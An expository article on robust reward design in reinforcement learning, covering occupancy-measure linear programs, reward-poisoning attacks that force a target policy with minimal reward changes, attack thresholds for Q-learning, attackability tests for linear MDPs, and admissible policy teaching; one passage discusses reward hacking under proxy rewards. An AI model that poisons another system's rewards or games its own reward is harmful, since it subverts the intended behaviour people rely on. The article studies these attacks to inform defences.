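# Robust reward design and planning when the reward signal may be poisoned or mis-specified

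## Rewards, policies and the ways a reward can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns to act by trying to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the reward function is the rule that produces it. Someone has to supply that function, and if it departs from what people want, an agent that optimises it well may behave badly. Making the agent better at optimising will not help. Researchers in robust reward design look for reward functions that still lead to good behaviour when the agent errs or the designer has misjudged the agent. Researchers in robust planning look for sensible ways for the agent to act on a reward that may be wrong.

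Both lines of work rest on a distinction between two reward functions. The *true reward* determines how good the agent's behaviour was, and the agent may never see it. The *observed reward* is the one the agent receives.

### States, actions and the score

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of finite sets of states and actions, a probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a) for each state and action, a distribution σ over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state.

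The discount factor makes later rewards count for less: with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, define the score of a policy as

ρ(π) = (1 − γ) · E[ R(s₁, a₁) + γ R(s₂, a₂) + γ² R(s₃, a₃) + … ],

where E is the average over everything random in the process. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights on the steps add up to one. The score is therefore a weighted average of reward per step, and a policy that earns 1 at every step scores 1. An optimal policy is one that no other policy outscores.

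Planning means finding an optimal policy when the transition probabilities and the reward function are both known. Reinforcement learning, in the narrower sense, has to work from sampled transitions, each of which records a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, treats this difference in information as one of the main divides between the two. The difference matters here because many of the guarantees for robust methods assume that the transition probabilities are known and only the reward is uncertain.

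### Planning as a linear program

The score is an awkward function of the policy. Changing one action in one state changes how often the agent visits every other state, and the effects compound. The usual way round this is to describe behaviour by where the agent spends its time. The occupancy measure ψ(s, a) of a policy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a:

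ψ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ].

The term in braces is 1 when the agent is in state s taking action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The shares add up to one. Since the reward at any step is R(s, a) for whichever pair the agent is at, swapping the order of the sums turns the score into

ρ(π) = Σ ψ(s, a) R(s, a),

with the sum over all state-action pairs. This is an inner product of two lists of numbers, one describing the behaviour and one describing the reward. A great deal of what follows depends on it.

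Not every list of shares is achievable, because an agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere. The flow constraints express exactly that. For every state s,

Σₐ ψ(s, a) = (1 − γ) σ(s) + γ Σ P(s′, a′, s) ψ(s′, a′),

where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′), and no share may be negative. The left side is the time spent in s. On the right stand the contribution from starting in s and the contribution from arriving there.

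These constraints hold for every policy, and anything that satisfies them comes from some policy. Banihashem and colleagues take this theorem from Syed, Bowling and Schapire, in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*. To recover the policy, divide each share by the total for its state: π(a|s) = ψ(s, a) / Σ ψ(s, a′), summing over the actions a′. Under that policy the state totals solve a system of linear equations that has only one solution when γ is below 1, so they must be the policy's own state totals. The formula breaks down in a state the agent never visits, where it asks for zero divided by zero. Any action will do there, and several policies then share one occupancy measure. Banihashem and colleagues rule the case out by assuming that every policy reaches every state. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, allow it. (They also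 leave out the factor 1 − γ, so their shares add up to 1/(1 − γ).)

Planning with a known reward now means maximising Σ ψ(s, a) R(s, a) subject to the flow constraints. This is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are linear, and known algorithms solve it in time polynomial in its size. *Efficient Global Planning in Large MDPs via Stochastic Primal-Dual Optimization* (2022) credits the formulation to Manne in 1960. The achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions, and a linear objective always reaches its maximum at a corner. The corners correspond to deterministic policies, so randomising never raises the best score when the reward is certain, though it can when the reward is in doubt.

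Every linear program has a dual. In Van Roy's lecture notes *Linear Programming* (2025), the dual of the planning problem solves for a value V(s) for each state, meaning the total discounted reward still to come under optimal play. It minimises the sum of these values subject to V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′) for every state and action. With n states and m actions, this value version has n variables and nm constraints, according to the course notes *Linear programming formulation*, while the occupancy version has nm variables. At the optimum, the occupancy version can give an action a positive share of time only if that action's inequality in the value version holds with equality, which means the action is one of the best in its state.

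### A two-state example

A simple example has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay or move to B; in B it can only stay. Staying in A gives a reward of 1, moving to B gives 0, and staying in B gives r. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The layout comes from a textbook problem by Martin Puterman, which Oyama's *Getting Started with a Simple Example* uses to demonstrate planning software, but the numbers here are simpler.

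There are three shares of time to find: a for staying in A, b for moving, c for staying in B. The flow constraints are

a + b = 0.1 + 0.9a and c = 0.9(b + c).

They give a = 1 − 10b and c = 9b, with b anywhere from 0 to 0.1. All achievable behaviour lies on a line segment. At one end (b = 0) the agent stays in A for good. At the other (b = 0.1) it moves at once and spends 90% of its discounted time in B. A policy that tosses a fair coin at each step in A lands at b = 1/11, close to the second end, since the agent soon leaves. The score is

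ρ = a + rc = 1 + (9r − 10)b,

a straight line in b whose slope depends on r. If 9r is below 10 the agent should stay, and if it is above 10 the agent should move. At r = 10/9, about 1.111, every policy ties.

| Reward r for staying in B | Score if the agent stays in A | Score if the agent moves to B | Share of time in B under the best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.900 | 0% |
| 1.10 | 1 | 0.990 | 0% |
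| 1.12 | 1 | 1.008 | 90% |
| 1.20 | 1 | 1.080 | 90% |

Raising r from 1.00 to 1.10 does not change the agent's behaviour, but raising it to 1.12 makes the agent move to the other state and stay there. The best score rises only from 1 to 1.008.

Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that this pattern is general. If two reward functions differ by at most δ in every entry, their optimal total values differ by at most δ/(1 − γ), or δ in units of score. The optimal policy has no such guarantee. Where two actions tie, Xu raises the value of one by a tiny ε and uses the equation linking values to rewards to find the reward function that would produce the new values. This reward function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, yet it makes the favoured action the only best one in that state. Away from ties, the policy is stable. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024)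 gives perhaps the simplest example, an agent on a grid whose reward is c times its horizontal position. The agent should go right for any positive c and left for any negative c, so a small change matters only at c = 0.

The same switch occurs in a less artificial setting, a five-by-five grid that Jueng (2026) studied in *Q-Learning Lab*. The goal is eight steps from the start and the pit is four. Reaching the goal pays 10, each step costs 0.1, and γ is 0.95. The pit normally carries a penalty, but Jueng raised its reward and found that the optimal policy switches from the goal to the pit at 7.774. Walking to the goal is worth 6.38 in total discounted reward, while walking to the pit is worth about 0.857 times the pit's reward minus 0.285, and the two are equal when the pit's reward is 7.774.

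A jump in behaviour does not always lower the true score by much. If every entry of the observed reward is within δ of the true reward, each policy's score is off by at most δ, so an agent that optimises the observed reward loses at most 2δ of true score. In the example, suppose the true reward for staying in B is 1.10 and the agent observes 1.12. It moves to B when it should have stayed in A, and scores 0.99 instead of 1. Now suppose being in B harms someone, so the true reward there is −1. An observed reward of 1.10 is badly wrong but does no damage, because the agent stays in A. An observed reward of 1.12 is only slightly more wrong, but the agent moves to B and its true score falls from 1 to −0.9. A jump in behaviour is dangerous when the observed and true rewards differ by a lot in some entry.

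### Four faults

Such disagreements arise in different ways, and the remedies depend on which one is at work.

An attacker may alter the reward on purpose, which is called reward poisoning. In the model of Banihashem and colleagues, the attacker knows the whole decision process and wants the agent to adopt a particular target policy, so it makes the smallest change to the reward that renders this policy optimal by a chosen gap. In one of their test environments, a navigation task with nine states, an agent that trusts the poisoned reward gets a true score of −0.26, while the best policy scores 0.45. However, an agent that knows the attacker changed the reward as little as possible can rule out many candidates for the true reward.

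A proxy reward is an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, written by a designer or inferred by a system from people's feedback, with no intent to cause harm. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lists both origins and defines reward hacking by the existence of a state-action pair whose reward the proxy greatly overestimates. That definition seems too wide, because an overestimate at a pair the policy never reaches has no effect on the proxy's error about that policy, Σ ψ(s, a) (proxy − true). It also seems too narrow, because underestimates can do the same harm. If the true rewards for staying are 1 in A and 0.8 in B, and the proxy has B right but gives A only 0.5, the agent leaves A and its true score drops to 0.72, even though the proxy overestimates nothing.

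A failure of learning can also easily be mistaken for a fault in the reward. When Jueng set the pit's reward to 5, which is below the threshold, the optimal policy still led to the goal. The learning agent nevertheless ended in the pit in all ten runs, because it kept falling into the nearby pit before it had discovered anything better. Jueng at first blamed the reward. At a pit reward of 20 the agent's behaviour looks the same, but the reward is at fault because the optimal policy also leads to the pit. Telling the two cases apart requires computing the optimal policy, which is feasible on a small grid but often infeasible on a large problem.

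Sometimes the agent, or whoever plans for it, has only partial knowledge of the reward. The reward functions that could be the true one, given that knowledge, form a reward set. This situation is common in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from observed behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) measures an occupancy measure's suboptimality gap under a reward, which is its shortfall from the best achievable score. The gap is zero exactly when the behaviour is optimal. In the example, if an expert stays in A and the gap is zero, even someone who already knew the other two rewards could conclude only that r is at most 10/9, so it might be 1.1 or −1000.

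The fourth fault is in the designer's model of the agent. The designer, who sets the reward, knows what it wants, but the follower, who responds to the reward, does something the designer did not predict. Wu and colleagues distinguish three reasons for this: the follower may have several optimal policies and pick one the designer dislikes, it may perceive the reward differently from how the designer imagined, or it may fail to optimise fully. Their motivating case is network security, where a defender plants fake hosts to lure an intruder. This reverses the roles in reward poisoning, because the defender manipulates the reward and the intruder is the follower.

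These three faults overlap. Reasoning about a poisoned reward or a bad proxy usually produces a set of possible true rewards, so the first two faults become cases of the third.

### Choosing a reward and choosing a policy

A designer facing one of these faults chooses the reward, and the follower's policy results from that choice. An agent with a doubtful reward can choose only its policy, because it does not control the true reward.

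In the two-state example, a designer who wants the follower in B must set r above 10/9. How far above depends on how badly the designer may have misjudged the follower. An agent that knows only that r lies between 1.00 and 1.20 must instead choose between staying, which guarantees a score of 1, and moving, which yields anything from 0.90 to 1.08. If it maximizes its worst-case score (the maximin criterion), it stays. It could also minimize its largest possible shortfall from the best policy (minimax regret), which may call for a mixture of staying and moving.

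Designing a reward is also often computationally harder than choosing a policy. The policy-chooser's planning problem often stays linear, with some extra constraints, whereas the designer's optimisation problem contains the follower's. Wu and colleagues replace the inner problem with its optimality conditions, which require that each action in each state either is among the best available or takes up none of the follower's time. Each of these either-or conditions needs a variable that can only be 0 or 1. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and all known methods for solving these can take exponentially long in the worst case.

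A cleverer formulation is unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Ben-Porat and colleagues that the reward design problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for solving any NP-hard problem exactly, but Ben-Porat and colleagues also gave a polynomial-time method for finding approximate solutions to this one. The problem is NP-hard when the designer wants the best outcome it can get from any policy the follower might adopt. A designer who has already chosen a policy, and needs only a reward that induces it, can find that reward with a linear program.

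## The smallest reward change that forces a chosen policy

A designer who can write the whole reward function has no trouble inducing a given policy: pay the agent for that policy's own actions and nothing for any others. Usually, though, the agent already has a reward function, and changing it costs money or attracts attention. The forcing problem is to find the smallest change that makes a target policy win by a required gap. With original reward R̄, target policy π† and gap ε, it reads

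minimise ‖R − R̄‖ subject to ρ(π†, R) ≥ ρ(π, R) + ε for every other deterministic policy π.

The double bars can stand for any norm, such as the sum of the absolute changes or the largest absolute change. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) states the problem this way for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, and proves that it always has a solution. The transition probabilities do not change, so each policy keeps its occupancy measure and its score is a fixed weighted sum of the unknown rewards. Every constraint is therefore linear, and the problem is convex. The constraints compare π† only with other deterministic policies because a randomised policy can depart from π† so rarely that it scores almost the same, and no reward could keep a fixed gap between π† and all such policies.

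In the two-state example with r = 1, staying in A scores 1 and moving to B scores 0.9. Suppose the target policy is to move, and moving must outscore staying by 0.1. The reward change must then raise the score of moving relative to staying by 0.2, and the smallest change that does this depends on how its size is measured.

| Measure of size | Staying in A (was 1) | Moving to B (was 0) | Staying in B (was 1) | Size of change |
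| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of changes | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Root of summed squares | 0.890 | 0.011 | 1.099 | 0.148 |
| Largest change | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.10 |

The reward for moving barely changes in the second row because the agent moves only once, which gives that reward little weight in the score.

### Comparing the target with its neighbours

An agent with |A| actions in each of |S| states has |A| to the power |S| deterministic policies. Requiring the target policy to beat every other policy by ε takes 511 constraints with two actions and nine states, and about 10³⁰ with two actions and 100 states, which is far too many to write down. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that nearly all of these constraints are redundant. The target only needs to beat its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state, by ε. There are |S|(|A| − 1) neighbours, so nine states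 require 9 constraints and 100 states require 100.

The proof for both discounted and average rewards is in an extended paper, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*. Let Q(s, a; π) be the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, and let μ(s; π) be the share of time π spends in s. For any two policies,

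ρ(π) − ρ(π′) = Σ μ(s; π′) · [Q(s, π(s); π) − Q(s, π′(s); π)],

with the sum over all states. If π′ is a neighbour of π, only one term survives. So a target that beats all its neighbours must have the higher Q in every state, and by the same identity it then outscores every other policy, though so far perhaps by less than ε.

The full gap of ε also holds for a rival that differs from the target in several states. Because the target scores higher, there is at least one of those states where switching to the target's action would not lower the rival's score. Repeating such switches until only one difference remains produces a neighbour of the target that scores at least as high as the original rival. Every neighbour scores at least ε less than the target, so the original rival does too.

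Both steps need every policy to spend some time in every state, a condition known as ergodicity. A variant of the two-state example shows how they fail without it. The agent can now work in B for a reward of 10 or rest there for nothing, and the target policy is to stay in A and rest in B. Moving to B and resting there scores 0. Staying in A but planning to work in B scores 1, the same as the target, because the agent never reaches B. Changing both actions scores 9, but comparing the target only with its neighbours would miss this better policy. No reward can break the tie between the two policies that stay in A, because they behave identically, so the forcing problem as stated has no solution.

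States that the agent rarely visits cause a milder version of the same problem. For the target policy to outscore a neighbour by ε, the Q-value of its action must exceed that of the neighbour's action by ε divided by the share of time the neighbour spends in that state. With ε = 0.1 and a 1% share, the required difference in Q is 10.

### From incentives to attacks

The forcing problem grew out of work on incentives. In *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) considered a principal, such as a teacher or an online shop, that wants an agent to follow a particular policy but cannot give it orders. The principal can attach non-negative payments to states, provided their expected discounted total stays within a budget. A linear program finds the cheapest payments for which, in every state, the target policy's action leads to a next state with a higher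 expected value, by a fixed margin, than any other action.

Rewards that depend only on the state cannot induce every policy. For example, if an agent can stay or move in each of two states, the policy of staying in both would require each state to be worth more than the other, which is impossible. Zhang and Parkes note that rewards for state-action pairs avoid this problem, since the principal can then reward the target policy's actions directly.

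Inducing a target policy may require more than the incentive budget, in which case the principal might look for the best policy it can induce within the budget. Zhang and Parkes (2008) proved in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* that this problem is NP-hard by reducing the knapsack problem to it. In the reduction, the agent decides item by item what to carry. Each item's weight is a penalty to the agent, its value goes to the principal, and the incentive budget is the knapsack's capacity. If the target is fixed in advance, the principal doesn't have to choose which items the agent should carry.

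All this assumes that the principal knows the agent's reward. If it does not, it can guess the reward, offer incentives that would work if the guess were right, and observe the agent's new policy. A wrong guess is still informative, because the new policy must be optimal for the agent's true reward plus the incentives. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gives an algorithm of this kind that runs in polynomial time and converges at a logarithmic rate with probability arbitrarily close to one.

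An attacker who poisons a reward solves a problem similar to the principal's, but can lower rewards as well as raise them, and minimises the size of the change, to avoid detection, rather than the payout. Ma and colleagues applied the idea in 2019 to agents that learn from a fixed batch of data, and Rakhsha and colleagues extended it to changes in the transition probabilities. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, object that both attacks require complete knowledge of the decision process, which an attacker would seldom have in a large environment. A defender may still want to assume that the attacker has this knowledge, as Banihashem and colleagues do when they invert the forcing problem to recover the possible true rewards.

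### How much forcing costs

The cost is easiest to see when the attacker leaves the rewards for the target's own actions alone. Lowering the reward for some other action a in state s then affects only one neighbour, the one that takes a in s. Its score falls by μ(s; neighbour) for each unit of reduction. The smallest sufficient cut is therefore

χ(s, a) = max(0, ρ(neighbour) − ρ(π†) + ε) / μ(s; neighbour),

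with both scores taken under the original reward. In the two-state example this is (1 − 0.9 + 0.1)/1 = 0.2, which is the first row of the table. No cut interferes with any other, so this solution is the best of its kind under every measure of size.

Letting the attacker also raise the target policy's rewards cannot increase the reward change needed, so the size of χ is an upper bound for the unrestricted problem. Rakhsha and colleagues also prove a lower bound of α/2 times the largest entry of χ. Here α is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two state-action pairs. It is 1 if all pairs have the same next-state probabilities and 0 if some two pairs never lead to the same state. The lower bound can be far below the upper one. In the four-state chain they used for testing, an action succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise sends the agent to a random state. That gives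 α = 0.1, so if size means the largest change, the lower bound is a twentieth of the upper bound. For discounted rewards, the extended paper's factor works out to (1 − γ + γα)/2, applied to a χ computed with zero gap.

The attack is quick to compute when it changes only the rewards. On a 100-state version of the chain, Rakhsha and colleagues found the best reward change in 0.61 seconds, while an approximate solution that also altered transitions took 273 seconds. An attack that alters only the transitions requires solving a non-convex problem and may be impossible, for instance when all the rewards are equal.

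Leaving the target policy's rewards alone reduces the total change an attacker makes against an agent that is still learning, although it doubles the largest single change in the example from 0.1 to 0.2. The attacker then changes rewards only when the agent departs from the target, which happens less and less often if the agent's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero. An attacker who has altered the target's own rewards has to keep altering them after the agent complies. In Rakhsha and colleagues' simulations, the total change under the unrestricted solution grew in proportion to time, while the average change per step under the restricted one fell towards zero.

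### When each change has a maximum size

Poisoning always works in these results because nothing limits how much the attacker may change a reward. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) limits the change at each step to at most Δ in either direction. (Limiting how many reward samples the attacker may corrupt is a different restriction and needs different methods.) The agent uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state.

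Zhang and colleagues prove that, whatever the attacker does, the agent's estimates eventually stay within Δ/(1 − γ) of the true optimal values, the same distance as in Xu's bound. Poisoning can therefore close a gap of at most 2Δ/(1 − γ) between the values of two actions. Let d be the smallest difference in value, over all states, between the best action and the second best, and let D be the largest amount by which the target policy's action falls short of the best one. In the two-state example, where r = 1 and the target is to move, staying in A is worth 10 and moving is worth 9, so d = D = 1.

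| Limit Δ on each change | What happens eventually | Threshold in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − γ)d/2 | The agent learns the true optimal policy | 0.05 |
| Below (1 − γ)D/2 | The attacker cannot hold the agent to the target | 0.05 |
| Above (1 + γ)D/2 | Some attack holds the agent to the target | 0.95 |

The theorems do not settle whether an attack can succeed between the last two thresholds. The upper threshold, which guarantees success, is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the lower, a factor of 19 at γ = 0.9 and 199 at γ = 0.99. In the example, the attacker needs only slightly more than the lower threshold. Lowering the reward for staying in A and raising the other two makes moving optimal as soon as each change exceeds 0.05.

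Zhang and colleagues conclude from the lower thresholds that a defender should design the reward so that good actions beat bad ones by a wide margin. Multiplying every reward by ten widens all the margins tenfold, but this helps only if the attacker's limit does not grow with the rewards.

An attack must also finish within the agent's lifetime to be a threat. A non-adaptive attack, whose changes depend only on the current transition, takes a time bounded by the fifth power of the number of steps the agent needs to try every action in every state. For an agent that explores by occasional random actions, that number can grow exponentially with the number of states, as it does when Zhang and colleagues lengthen their illustrative five-state chain. In their abstract, they describe exponential time as a requirement for non-adaptive attacks, but their general theorem gives only an upper bound.

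An adaptive attack also uses the agent's current estimates. Zhang and colleagues construct one that steers the agent to the states the attacker cares about, one at a time, starting with the most distant. Their bound on the time this takes includes a factor of (|A| divided by the exploration rate)ᵏ, where k is the number of those states. With two actions and 10% exploration, each additional state multiplies the factor by 20. The bound is polynomial in |S| only if k grows no faster than the logarithm of |S| and the agent can travel between states in polynomial time, so an attacker who wants to dictate behaviour in every state has no polynomial guarantee. The proof also assumes that Δ is large enough never to constrain the attack.

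### When actions share features

So far, each state-action pair has had its own reward, which the attacker could change independently. This is rarely true of large problems. In a linear Markov decision process, a list of d features φ(s, a) describes each pair. The transition probabilities are linear in these features, and the reward is their weighted sum, φ(s, a)·θ. Changing the reward for one action may therefore require the attacker to change the rewards for others.

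Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, turn this into a test. They call a problem attackable if, against any learner whose average shortfall vanishes, an attacker can enforce the target in all but a vanishing fraction of episodes at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The test looks for new weights θ† at each step of the episode that make the gap ε as large as possible, subject to three constraints:

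- in every state the target visits, its action has a Q at least ε higher than any other action's;
- the rewards for the target's own actions stay exactly as they were, so that the agent's compliance costs the attacker nothing;
- the length of θ† is at most √d, which keeps the rewards bounded.

This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently when states and actions are finite. The problem is attackable if and only if the optimal ε is positive. Otherwise, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call it intrinsically robust.

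A problem with one state, two actions and one feature can be robust. Suppose the feature is 0.5 for the target action and 1 for the other, and θ = 0.8, so the rewards are 0.4 and 0.8. Keeping the target's reward at 0.4 fixes θ† at 0.8, and the best ε is −0.4. The attacker could still report a low reward whenever the agent tries the second action, but a learner that relies on the features will infer that action's value from its many observations of the first, and will keep trying it. A learner that kept a separate estimate for each action, without using the features, would be misled by the false reports. Robustness here means that some standard learner resists every small attack, and the proof uses LSVI-UCB, which fits values as linear functions of the features.

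Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also use the test to recover the earlier guarantee for Q-learning that attacks succeed above the upper threshold. To do so, they give each pair its own feature and replace the limit on the length of θ† with a limit Δ on each change.

To try the test on more realistic problems, they took three simulated control tasks and trained a neural network to describe each one with approximately linear features. The targets were for a running robot to run backwards, a car to climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum to hold still at a right angle instead of standing upright. Because training is random, the test classified the same task as attackable in some runs and robust in others. They collected 100 representations of each kind and attacked each for up to 20,000 episodes.

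| Task | Classed as attackable: agent adopted the target | Classed as robust: agent did not adopt the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half-Cheetah (running robot) | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The right-hand column matters most to a defender because it shows that the attack succeeded in 7% to 12% of the cases that the test had passed as safe. The verdict applies to the learned features rather than the task, since one task can receive both verdicts depending on the features. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore give no guarantee for the original, non-linear environment.

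## Choosing a reward under which every near-optimal policy is acceptable

Often a designer mainly wants an agent to avoid certain actions. For example, a robot crossing a park may take any path that stays off the grass. The designer could change the reward to force one particular permitted path, but another might require a smaller change. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies how to use this freedom when designing the reward.

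Their designer lists the permitted actions in each state. A deterministic policy is admissible if it takes only permitted actions in the states it visits; what it would do in states it never reaches is irrelevant. The agent receives a new reward R in place of the original reward R̄ and adopts some deterministic policy that scores less than ε below the best under R. The designer does not know which one. Writing OPT(R) for this set of near-optimal policies, the problem is

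minimise over R the largest value, over π in OPT(R), of ‖R − R̄‖ − λ ρ(π, R̄),
subject to every policy in OPT(R) being admissible.

The norm is the square root of the summed squares. The weight λ is how much reward change the designer would accept for one more unit of original score, so with λ = 0 only the size of the change matters. Taking the largest value means assuming the agent picks the near-optimal policy that does worst on the original task. If all the admissible policies behave identically and λ = 0, the problem is the same as the forcing problem.

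### Why more freedom makes the problem harder

Keeping the agent away from forbidden actions is easy if the designer can change the reward by any amount, but hard if the change must be small. With no limit, the designer can subtract a large penalty from the reward for every forbidden action. Admissible policies never take those actions, so their scores stay the same, and a large enough penalty ensures that no other policy is near-optimal. The agent then scores within ε of the best admissible policy.

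Suppose one state has three actions that each have reward 6, one of them is forbidden, and ε = 1 and λ = 0. The smallest change that works lowers the forbidden action's reward to 5.5 and raises one permitted action's reward to 6.5. The designer can raise either permitted action, so there are two equally good solutions. Their average gives 5.5 to the forbidden action and 6.25 to each permitted one, and this gap of 0.75 is smaller than ε. The set of acceptable rewards is therefore not convex, but a union of convex pieces, one for each admissible policy that could be optimal. With two permitted actions in each of 24 states, there can be almost 17 million pieces.

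*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) poses a stricter problem that is easier to solve. The goal is a reward under which every policy on a list of acceptable ones is optimal and every other policy scores less. The paper gives polynomial-time algorithms that either construct such a reward or establish that none exists. In one example with two states and two actions, no such reward exists for a certain three of the four policies, because any reward that makes all three optimal makes the fourth optimal too. A reward can still rank those three above the fourth if their own scores may differ. Admissible policy teaching requires only that at least one admissible policy beat all the inadmissible ones by ε. That is always achievable when an admissible policy exists, but someone has to choose which policy should win.

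Banihashem and colleagues prove that even a rough answer is hard to find. For any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems whose cheapest solution costs at most some amount ξ from problems whose cheapest solution costs more than

ξ · √((|S||A|)^(1−p)).

This holds with λ = 0, for any fixed ε > 0 and any fixed discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. With 10,000 state-action pairs and p close to zero, the factor approaches 100. There is therefore probably no polynomial-time method that always comes within this factor of the optimum. The theorem concerns worst cases, so some methods may still do well on typical problems.

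The proof starts from exact cover by 3-sets, an NP-complete problem. Given 3k elements and a list of three-element subsets, the problem is to decide whether some k of the subsets cover every element exactly once. Banihashem and colleagues build a decision process with a state for each element and a state for each subset. In an element's state, the agent can take a forbidden action or move to any subset that contains the element. Moving to a subset falls short of the required gap, but raising the reward in that subset's state from 0 to 1 makes up the difference. Every element must therefore belong to at least one subset whose reward is raised.

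An additional state limits how many subsets the designer can raise. Its forbidden action leads to a random subset, so each raise makes that action more attractive, and the permitted action stays sufficiently better only while the raises total at most about k. If an exact cover exists, the designer raises the k subsets in it, at a cost of √k. If none exists, the designer has to change rewards in the element states or in the additional state. The construction contains many copies of these states, and the change has to be made in every copy. With enough copies, the two costs differ by as much as the theorem states.

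### Picking one policy to force

Banihashem and colleagues replace the problem with a surrogate in which the designer chooses an admissible policy π along with the reward:

minimise over π and R the value of ‖R − R̄‖ − λ ρ(π, R̄),
subject to every policy in OPT(R) agreeing with π in all the states π visits.

Any reward that satisfies this constraint also satisfies the original one, because all the near-optimal policies then behave exactly like π. The surrogate can change the reward slightly more than necessary, since π must also outperform the other admissible policies. In the example with three equal rewards, it lowers the rewards of the other two actions to 5.67 and raises the reward of the chosen one to 6.67. The size of this change is 0.82, compared with 0.71 for the original problem.

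The waste has a limit. Let μ_min be the smallest non-zero share of time that any deterministic policy spends in any state. The best surrogate solution is worse than the true optimum, as measured by the original objective, by at most

(ε / μ_min) · √(|S||A|).

The proof starts with the best reward for the original problem and a policy that is optimal under it, then lowers the reward for every other action by ε/μ_min in each state that policy visits. Any policy that behaves differently spends at least a share μ_min of its time in a state where it takes one of these actions, so it loses at least ε. The change affects at most |S||A| entries, which gives the bound. The bound can be very loose. With ε = 0.1, μ_min = 0.01 and 100 state-action pairs, it is 100, twice the largest reward in any of the experiments below. In the three-action example it is 1.73, while the actual loss is 0.11.

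The surrogate is just as hard to approximate in the worst case, but it splits into a search over policies, which is the hard part, and the forcing problem for a given policy, which can be approximated efficiently even when some policies never reach some states. The approximation solves a convex program in the rewards R, the action values Q and the state values V. In each state the target policy visits, its action must have a higher Q than any other action by a margin of ε divided by the smallest share of time that a policy making this one departure could spend in the state. In the remaining states, V must be at least as large as every Q. This constraint accounts for whatever the agent might gain there. The resulting reward always forces the target policy, and its objective value exceeds the minimum by at most the square root of the sum of the squared margins.

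### When actions do not affect what happens next

The designer can skip the search over policies if every action in a state leads to the same distribution over next states. Every policy then spends the same share of time μ(s) in state s, so the agent has no reason to look ahead and the designer can treat each state separately.

In this case the best policy to force is the one that takes the permitted action with the highest original reward in each state. It has the best score among admissible policies, and forcing it requires the smallest change to the reward. Suppose a modified reward makes some other permitted action optimal. Swapping the modified rewards of the two actions makes the originally better one optimal by the same margin and takes the reward no further from the original.

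Let b be that action in state s. The optimal solution finds a threshold x, lowers every other reward above x down to x, and sets the reward for b to x + ε/μ(s). The threshold solves

Σ max(0, R̄(s, a) − x) = x + ε/μ(s) − R̄(s, b),

with the sum over all actions except b. The left side is the total of the cuts and the right side is the raise. They must be equal because, with squared costs, moving x up slightly saves an amount proportional to the total of the cuts and costs an amount proportional to the raise.

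For example, suppose there is one state, so μ(s) = 1, and let ε = 1. Two forbidden actions have rewards of 7 and 6, and two permitted actions have rewards of 3 and 2. If x lies between 3 and 6, the equation becomes (7 − x) + (6 − x) = x − 2, which gives x = 5.

| Action | Original reward | Threshold solution | Penalties only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Forbidden | 6 | 5 | 2 |
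| Permitted | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Permitted | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Size of change | | 3.74 | 6.40 |

Penalising the forbidden actions without rewarding a permitted one costs 6.40, about 70% more. Forcing the weaker permitted action would cost 4.55.

Once actions affect transitions, the best admissible policy may no longer be the one that can be induced with the smallest change to the rewards. One reason is that the required change depends on how the policy divides its time among state-action pairs. Suppose we change only the rewards a policy collects, to raise its score by c. If the policy spends all its time on one pair, the change has Euclidean norm c, because the changed reward counts at every step. If it divides its time equally among nine pairs, the norm is 3c. Inducing a long route to a good goal can therefore require a larger change than inducing a short loop that earns less.

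### Two simple choices and a local search

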